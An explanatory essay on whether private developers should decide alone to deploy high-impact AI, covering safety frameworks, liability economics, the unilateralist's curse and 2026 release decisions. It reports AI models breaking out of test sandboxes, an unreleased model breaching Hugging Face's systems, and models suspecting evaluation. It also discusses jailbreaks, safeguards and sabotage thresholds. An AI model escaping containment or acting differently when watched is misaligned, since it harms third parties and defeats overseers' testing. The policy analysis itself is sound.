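# Should a private company decide alone to deploy a high-impact AI system? The national-security case for public oversight

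## Who decides today whether an AI system is released?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and sell access to them for programming, research, office work and other uses. Because the models can also find flaws in software or help with laboratory work, governments have come to see some of them as a national-security matter. The company that trained a model usually decides, under rules it wrote itself, when to release it, who may use it and with what restrictions. Government bodies test some models before release, a few laws require companies to disclose information, and in 2026 the US government stepped in to stop a release.

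### Forms of deployment

Training produces a file of numbers called the model's "weights". Whoever holds the weights can run the model, and everyone else has to send requests to the holder's computers. Deployment, which means putting a model to use, takes four main forms. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and automated systems use the model. With limited access, the developer lets only chosen organisations use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. With general access, the public can use the model through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to it. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights.

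A developer can cut off access in the first three cases. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that was studying open weights, OpenAI (2024) gave this as one reason for offering GPT-3 only through an API. Together with Microsoft, the company later disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models. If OpenAI had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a commentary in the law and policy journal Just Security, points out that no one can withdraw open weights.

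Ending access to a model does not undo what users have already done with it, and a deployment can no longer be reversed once someone steals the weights. Harm can also occur before release. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists the breach among several episodes in which models got past safeguards during testing. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now describes three stages (research in isolated environments, internal deployment, and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Oversight that begins at public release would not cover the first two stages.

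Release also involves more than a yes-or-no decision. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. The company also chooses how strict the safeguards are, which can matter as much as the release date. In early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), while Anthropic maintained that protection was as robust as before.

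### What makes a system high-impact, and how developers test for it

A system is high-impact if its use, misuse or malfunction could materially affect national security, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. Companies use narrower definitions. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can discover unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out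 sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 show roughly how a developer looks for such capabilities. To test hacking skill, the company had the model search for 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. It found 89.6 per cent of them, while Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. In the biology tests, teams of experts worked through research scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same results would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

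Other tests examine how a model behaves. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and set more than 1,800 tasks in it, most of which the model could solve only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Finally, testers attack the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous tasks.

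These figures are not conclusive. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator thezvi reviewed the biology results and agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell how much higher the numbers would have to be to reach it. In the conduct tests, both 5.2 models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

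### The company safety framework

A company uses its safety framework to turn test results into a decision. In this public document, the developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, the safeguards those capabilities require and the people who decide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an unusually detailed example. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary.

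Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and the other covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third covers models with enough access and independence to commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, such as inside an AI company. The fourth covers the automation of research, above all AI research. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic restricts Mythos partly because of that risk. OpenAI's framework does have one.

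The definition of the research threshold leaves much to judgement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. "Dramatically" means double the usual rate, or two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives an example: if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July version added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made it far faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had written on its page about the policy that ruling out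 that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In November 2026 Anthropic had to apply this definition to itself. The independent evaluator METR had examined the company's August risk report with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 9 November, in the technical report that accompanied Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the research threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day it told US securities regulators that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what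 it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects. thezvi was more critical and thought METR's evidence ruled out confidence that the released model was below the threshold. Outsiders could dispute Anthropic's determination in public, but only that determination counted under the policy.

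Outside reviewers cannot hold up a deployment at Anthropic. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", a member of staff, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must both approve in advance only if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway. External reviewers, whom Anthropic selects with the trust's approval, get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. Since these reports come out every three to six months and not with each model, the comments may well concern a model that is already in use. OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework*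 (2025), an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

The company can also change the document. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that in the first version Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay only if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong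 evidence that all its serious competitors can show their own models to be safe and it has not yet matched them. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

Some of the amendments made the policy stricter. Since April the trust has been able to ask for an external review, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose where it has made redactions. But Anthropic needed no outsider's consent for any of the amendments, including those that loosened the policy. Free Press Journal reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its own framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

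In the same policy, however, Anthropic writes that third parties should probably govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

### How the voluntary arrangement grew

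Whether a company should decide alone to release an AI model has been an open question since 2019, when OpenAI built GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. No public authority took part in deciding how to release GPT-2 or its successor, GPT-3. OpenAI worried about uses such as fraudulent email, so it published a small version of GPT-2 first and larger ones over the following months, to give people time to study the effects. It saw no significant misuse and released the full weights that November. A year later, it withheld the weights of GPT-3 and sold access instead, which it said at the time also helped pay for its research.

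The US government became involved in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models (initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report their training runs, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. It did not require them to get permission before releasing a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

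Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and look for weaknesses in safeguards. Both began in 2023 as AI "safety" institutes and took their present names in 2025. Their access to unreleased models began by agreement with the developers, and in 2024 OpenAI praised the American institute's approach for being voluntary. UK AISI tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before its release, as did METR. Under such agreements, testers can find and report a problem, but the company decides what to do about it.

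### Five degrees of public oversight

Public oversight can mean any legal or institutional role for government in the deployment decision. It comes in degrees, which differ most clearly in what happens when officials do nothing.

| Degree | What the developer must do | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | Report or publish specified facts, such as test results | The release goes ahead |
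| Independent testing | Give an outside evaluator access before release | The release goes ahead after the tests |
| Notice with time to object | Tell the government, then wait for a fixed period | The release goes ahead when the period ends |
| Power to block or withdraw | Obey an order to hold the model back or end access | The release goes ahead |
| Prior licence | Obtain permission first | The model stays unreleased |

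The 2023 reporting duty required disclosure, as do the frontier-AI laws of California and New York. Developers already keep documents for this purpose. OpenAI (2026), for example, publishes a separate governance framework that explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU. CAISI and UK AISI test models independently with developers' consent, and a law could make that testing mandatory. A waiting period gives the government time to warn, negotiate or go to court, but its objection is not binding unless another law makes it so. A commentary in Just Security argues for the fourth degree, a regulator that can test a model before release and block it if the risk is unacceptable. It also raises the possibility of licensing training runs above a certain size, which would move the decision to before training. A power to withdraw an open-weight model is useless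 once the weights are public, so a regulator would have to block the model before then.

The claim that a company should not decide alone is compatible with all five checks. A company can be alone in knowing the test results, in having run any tests, or in knowing that a release is coming. Disclosure, outside testing and notice each end one of these conditions, though the company still makes the final choice. Someone who takes "decide" to mean having the last word will therefore accept only a blocking power or a licence. Evidence that companies misjudge their own models supports some outside check but does not establish which one. The case for a licence also requires showing that the weaker checks would fail and that the government would judge well enough to justify holding a model back until it approves.

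## Why should a company not decide alone?

The argument that a company should not decide alone rests on four premises. A bad release mostly harms people outside the company. Competition rewards developers for releasing early. Governments know things about threats that companies do not. People who bear a serious risk should have a say in it, through institutions that answer to them. These premises support different kinds of oversight, and someone can accept one and reject another. Another reason is the unilateralist's curse, a statistical problem that would remain even if every developer cared only about the public good.

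### Harm to people outside the company

If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. A court might order the developer to pay damages, but the developer cannot pay more than it owns.

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn a company $2 billion and carry a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) is $5 billion. Society would lose $3 billion on average, so the company ought to hold the model back. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can lose only that amount. Its own expected loss is 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it would gain $1 billion on average by releasing the model.

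Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out this reasoning for people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Let *b* be the benefit of an activity to the firm, *x* the cost of its precautions, *p* the chance of an accident given those precautions, *L* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The activity is worthwhile for society if *b* > *x* + *pL*. A firm that is liable for any harm it causes but can pay no more than *y* goes ahead if *b* > *x* + *py*. When *y* is smaller than *L*, the firm can profit from an activity that costs society more than it brings in.

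Limited assets also weaken the incentive to take care. If better safeguards cost the invented company $1.5 billion and halved the risk, they would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm but save the company only $0.5 billion, so it would not buy them. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that firms with limited assets can instead take too much care under certain conditions, but argues that this cannot happen where precautions reduce the size of the harm but not its probability.

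The result depends on how the company's wealth compares with the possible harm. At the same odds, a company worth more than $200 billion would expect to lose more than $2 billion and would withhold the model. That assumes the victims can trace the harm to the model and win in court. If they had an even chance of doing so, the threat would deter only a company worth more than $400 billion. Under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, a developer that took proper care would have no financial reason to consider the remaining risk.

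The example also leaves out benefits to other people. If users gained more than $3 billion beyond what they paid for the model, releasing it would benefit society, but a company that had to pay for every harm would wrongly hold it back.

A government can correct these incentives without deciding on releases itself, for example by requiring insurance. An insurer covering the full $500 billion would charge at least $5 billion, and at that price the company would not release the system. But Shavell warns that full insurance removes a firm's reason to be careful if insurers cannot observe how careful it is. Insurers would also have to estimate the probability of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Requiring minimum assets instead would shut out firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell also lists direct safety regulation as a remedy, and says its value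 depends on the regulator's ability to devise suitable rules. Shavell (2005) later modeled insurance and asset requirements for individuals, and expected many but not all of the conclusions to hold for firms.

So the premise holds where the harm could exceed what the developer can pay, as it could in a pandemic or a long power grid failure. In those cases, the company's private calculation is unreliable.

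### Competition between developers

Suppose a developer believes that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model regardless of what the developer does. Releasing its own model would win the developer some customers, while waiting would win it none and leave it facing the same risk of catastrophe from the rival's model. Because the developer expects the same risk either way, the size of the catastrophe does not affect its choice.

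*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this result in a formal model of a race to build artificial general intelligence. In standard investment theory, by contrast, waiting becomes more valuable as mistakes become more costly. The paper also mentions safety researchers who said they resigned from leading AI companies in 2024 because commercial timelines were taking precedence over safety. Their testimony does not show how often competition changed a decision. In February 2026, Anthropic used a version of the argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

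A developer can leave the catastrophe out of its decision only if its own release adds no risk. The size of the disaster matters if a second dangerous model makes disaster more likely, or if the rival would also wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, with an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and finds that when neither is far ahead, both do better by pausing. Companies have less reason than states to pause, because they bear less of the loss.

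If competition is the problem, the remedy has to apply to all the competitors. A rule that binds every developer lets each of them delay deployment without losing customers to the others. An order to one company leaves its rivals free to deploy, and a national law still leaves out foreign developers.

### Mistakes by developers who mean well

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the episode to illustrate a general problem. When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, a harmful action will happen if just one of them mistakenly judges that it would do good. The more people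 who can act, the more likely this is.

If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of misjudging a harmful action and going ahead with it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose that releasing a model would be a mistake, and that each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of deciding to release it (these figures are also invented). The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for any single developer.

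Real developers' errors are probably not independent, since they use similar tests and face similar commercial pressures. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one mistaken release would fall from 41 to 10 per cent, but all five would release whenever they erred. They also couldn't check one another. A majority of the five would approve a mistaken release 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent if their errors were independent. Correlation weakens the argument from the number of developers, but it strengthens the case for an outside evaluator that uses different tests and has nothing to gain from the release.

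Giving a regulator a veto makes harmful releases less likely but also risks blocking beneficial ones. If the regulator also has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the developers, a mistaken release requires errors by both a developer and the regulator, so its probability falls from 41 to about 4 per cent. But the regulator would also block 10 per cent of beneficial releases, whereas without it at least one of the five developers would almost certainly have gone ahead. A regulator might block good releases more often if the public blamed it for disasters but not for missed benefits. If five agencies each held a veto, the chance that at least one would block a good release would be 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members as an example.

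The unilateralist's curse applies most clearly to open-weight models, because one developer's release is enough to give everyone the capability. When developers keep control of the weights, each release carries its own risk. Bostrom and colleagues expect the problem to be milder when people can undo the action.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that potential actors share their evidence, vote, or defer to existing laws. An actor who cannot consult the others can consider the case in which nobody else wants to go ahead, since its own estimate of the benefits would then probably be too high. National law only partly solves the problem, because it can recur among governments. If each country decides for itself, the one with the most favourable view of the model will allow it.

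*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that people who defied the consensus, such as the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, have often done great good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm, perhaps because other pressures to conform were so strong. The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. That exception covers much of what makes an AI system high-impact. It also suggests that honest error matters less in such areas than money and competition.

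### What the state knows

A developer knows its own model better than anyone else, but it may not know which groups are planning an attack or what equipment they have. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a proposal for a US federal law, says the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate. It lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, secure computing facilities and the ability to coordinate with other countries.

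The government may hold this information and still be unable to use it. Khan (2026) points out that evaluators would need security clearances, cooperation between agencies and arrangements for sharing data, none of which exist in usable form. Her critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, was published by the Institute for Security and Technology and shares its title with the OpenAI document. She thinks getting intelligence to the evaluators may prove much harder than gathering it. In her view, the government also lacks the model access, up-to-date testing methods and skilled staff needed for an evaluation, though it could acquire them. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), acknowledges the older objection that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs.

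Each side therefore has part of the information a good decision requires, which is a reason to share it before a release. This does not settle who should decide, because officials could brief cleared company staff and leave the choice to them. The split in information supports a government veto only when officials know something decisive that they cannot tell the company, and in that case neither the company nor the public can check whether the officials are right.

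### A say for those who bear the risk

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Just Security's commentary on the case approves of the decision but objects to how it was made. It argues that no government could have stopped Anthropic if it had chosen otherwise, and that a company's goodwill does not protect the people who depend on it, even if they are relieved by the outcome. This objection does not depend on evidence that companies choose badly.

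Requiring people to ask everyone they put at risk would be too strict as a general rule, since drivers, builders and farmers all impose some risk on others. The requirement is more plausible when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse and the people exposed cannot avoid it, which is why it bears on high-impact systems and not on AI products in general. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of three people able to take an action think it would do good, while almost all of the millions it would affect think the opposite. They suggest that it might be morally better to count the views of everyone affected, but leave the question open.

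It is difficult to give everyone affected by an AI release a say in the decision. A model released in San Francisco can help an attacker in Lagos or Warsaw, where people don't vote for the US Congress. The people who would benefit from a release also have a claim to a say, including the hospitals and banks that would use the model to repair their software. A national legislature represents some of these people and gives them a way to remove those who decide badly. This is better than leaving the decision to a company's board, but many people at risk would still have no say.

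### Security and democracy are different arguments

The first three premises and the unilateralist's curse concern the quality of decisions. Together they form a security argument that a government should take part because a company deciding alone will too often release something dangerous. The democratic argument is about who has the right to decide. A secret committee of experts that always judged correctly would satisfy the security argument but not the democratic one. An elected legislature that openly debated a dangerous model and allowed it would satisfy only the democratic argument.

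Concerns about security and democracy also lead to different institutions. Someone concerned mainly with security will want an executive-branch agency whose experts can act quickly, read classified intelligence and keep their findings from attackers. Someone concerned mainly with democracy will want a legislature to set the criteria, officials to publish their reasons and courts to hear complaints. This difference was already visible in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that a new executive order had put the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to do it.

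In the RUSI paper *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026), Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British defence think tank, examines what happens when the security argument dominates. She calls it "securitisation" when officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. Her main evidence is the executive order and the directive of 12 June. The order invited developers to give the government an early look at models above a classified threshold, but outsiders could not see the criteria. The directive restricted access to two Anthropic models, and customers in allied countries lost access overnight and had no say. She contrasts these measures with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to request information and evaluate models are set out in a published law.

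Hurel also sees a danger for the companies. Without a common standard, each negotiates with the government alone, and a company that wants public contracts or fears punishment has little power to refuse an officially voluntary request. She accepts that AI models matter to national security and that some decisions will involve classified information. She proposes publishing the criteria that trigger a review, limiting the government's access in time and scope, and sharing the rules with other countries.

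This would meet much of the democratic objection without giving up secrecy where officials need it. Publishing exactly how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous, but it is usually safe to publish who may block a release and on what grounds. A judge can also review secret evidence in private. Some conflict remains, because the public cannot fully assess a decision without seeing the evidence, and an emergency may not leave time for court review.

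### The companies agree in principle

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted in June 2026 that companies should not govern AI alone. OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) restated the company's "democratic vision" in July. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) said that "Self-assessment is not enough" and called for "a way to block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

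The two companies accept different versions of the principle. OpenAI wants the government to make the rules and test the most capable models before public release, but developers would still decide on each release. Anthropic would also give public authorities a way to stop a particular model.

Both companies have commercial reasons to support some regulation. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* noted in June that both expected to sell shares to the public later in the year. Investors may value predictable rules and a reputation for responsibility. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan calls its focus on catastrophic risks defensible but also "convenient", because it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and other harms that account for most AI regulation and its continuing costs. CSIS's *Toward a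 Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. Companies may find it easy to endorse rules they already follow. Large developers may also gain if smaller rivals find review harder to afford.

Parts of the proposals do not fit this suspicion well. According to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards* (2026), Anthropic asked Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Under Anthropic's framework, a company that obeyed the federal law could still face claims under state law. The framework would cover only developers that use large amounts of computing power and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly research budget above $1 billion. OpenAI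 also rejects blanket protection from liability.

None of this affects whether the argument is right, since the liability example and the unilateralist's curse apply whoever cites them, but it does affect how much weight the endorsements deserve. A company that asks for officials to have the power to block its releases gives better evidence that it believes the argument than one that asks for tests that cannot stop a release, so Anthropic's endorsement counts for more than OpenAI's. But Anthropic presents the blocking power as a range of options and says that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach, and its endorsement will place little burden on the company unless Congress passes such a law.

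## How have companies used their discretion?

In 2026 Anthropic kept a model with exceptional hacking skills from the public, and OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled another. No regulator ordered them to do so. That year Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, and both companies' models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

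Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, part of the news had already leaked in a draft blog post, through a badly configured publishing system. In it, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

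The model had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three cases. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers have patched all of these flaws.

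For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of a document that doesn't reveal its contents. Outsiders can verify that the company had these findings in April only after it publishes the details, by checking that they match the hash.

The British government could check the model more directly. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) received early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and could compare the model with earlier ones because it had run hacking tests since 2023. One of its hardest tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish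 the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In separate expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems.

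The AI Security Institute soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A reviewer who had approved the April version would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners might later use under the same name. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had by then completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the original Mythos result. Anthropic could give defenders a head start by withholding its model, but it couldn't keep the capability scarce for long.

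Anthropic limited access because it had no reliable way to block the model's most dangerous outputs. A program's maintainers and people planning to attack it may both ask the model to find flaws in the program, so a filter that stops the attackers also hinders the maintainers. Anthropic planned to develop new safeguards on a less capable model. In June it still believed that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for general access to a model of this kind.

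Anthropic did publish a 244-page account of the model's abilities and behaviour. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published such a document for a model it was not selling to the public.

### How Anthropic chose who could use it

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

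This selection left out many organisations that an attack could badly hurt. Power, water, healthcare and communications were not well represented until 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations where an attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

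The criterion makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with limited access. A hospital outside the programme still benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs software that the hospital runs. But it cannot use the model to examine its own specialised systems, and it has no one to appeal to if Anthropic turns it down. Three of the chosen companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also gave participants access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Anthropic was therefore choosing among organisations with which it had other business, though this doesn't show favouritism, because any sensible list of critical software companies would include all three.

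Wider access might not have made software safer any faster. By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that people could not verify, disclose and patch them quickly enough. Each new participant also gave intruders another possible way in. Within weeks of the launch, Just Security cited press reports that unauthorised users had got into Mythos and other Anthropic models. Anthropic nonetheless expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to eventually need tools this powerful.

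The US government had no formal role in choosing the partners, though Anthropic was discussing the model with officials. In late April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* relays a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed official cited concerns about security and computing power. In a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint and said it was still talking with the government about bringing others in.

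The government also had its own interests. It had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) describes a dispute between the two over the company's refusal to let the military use its software without conditions. By the end of April, officials were drafting guidance that would let federal agencies use Mythos despite the designation, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Officials were therefore opposing wider access for companies while seeking access for themselves, and the public could not tell how much of the objection was about danger.

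The June expansion was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others, but did not say whether officials had changed their minds or why. The episode shows that officials could influence access without a law, through a private negotiation whose terms nobody else could examine.

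### OpenAI's two decisions on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in August over its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

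On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, the first time it had placed a model at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

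OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating and less than four weeks after its first warning. Selected organisations received the model first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, while OpenAI offered Astra widely and relied on safeguards to restrict its dangerous abilities.

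OpenAI's decision therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked. In tests that used jailbreaks to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring to catch what the model does not refuse, and it concluded that these safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company accepted that they would also interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems.

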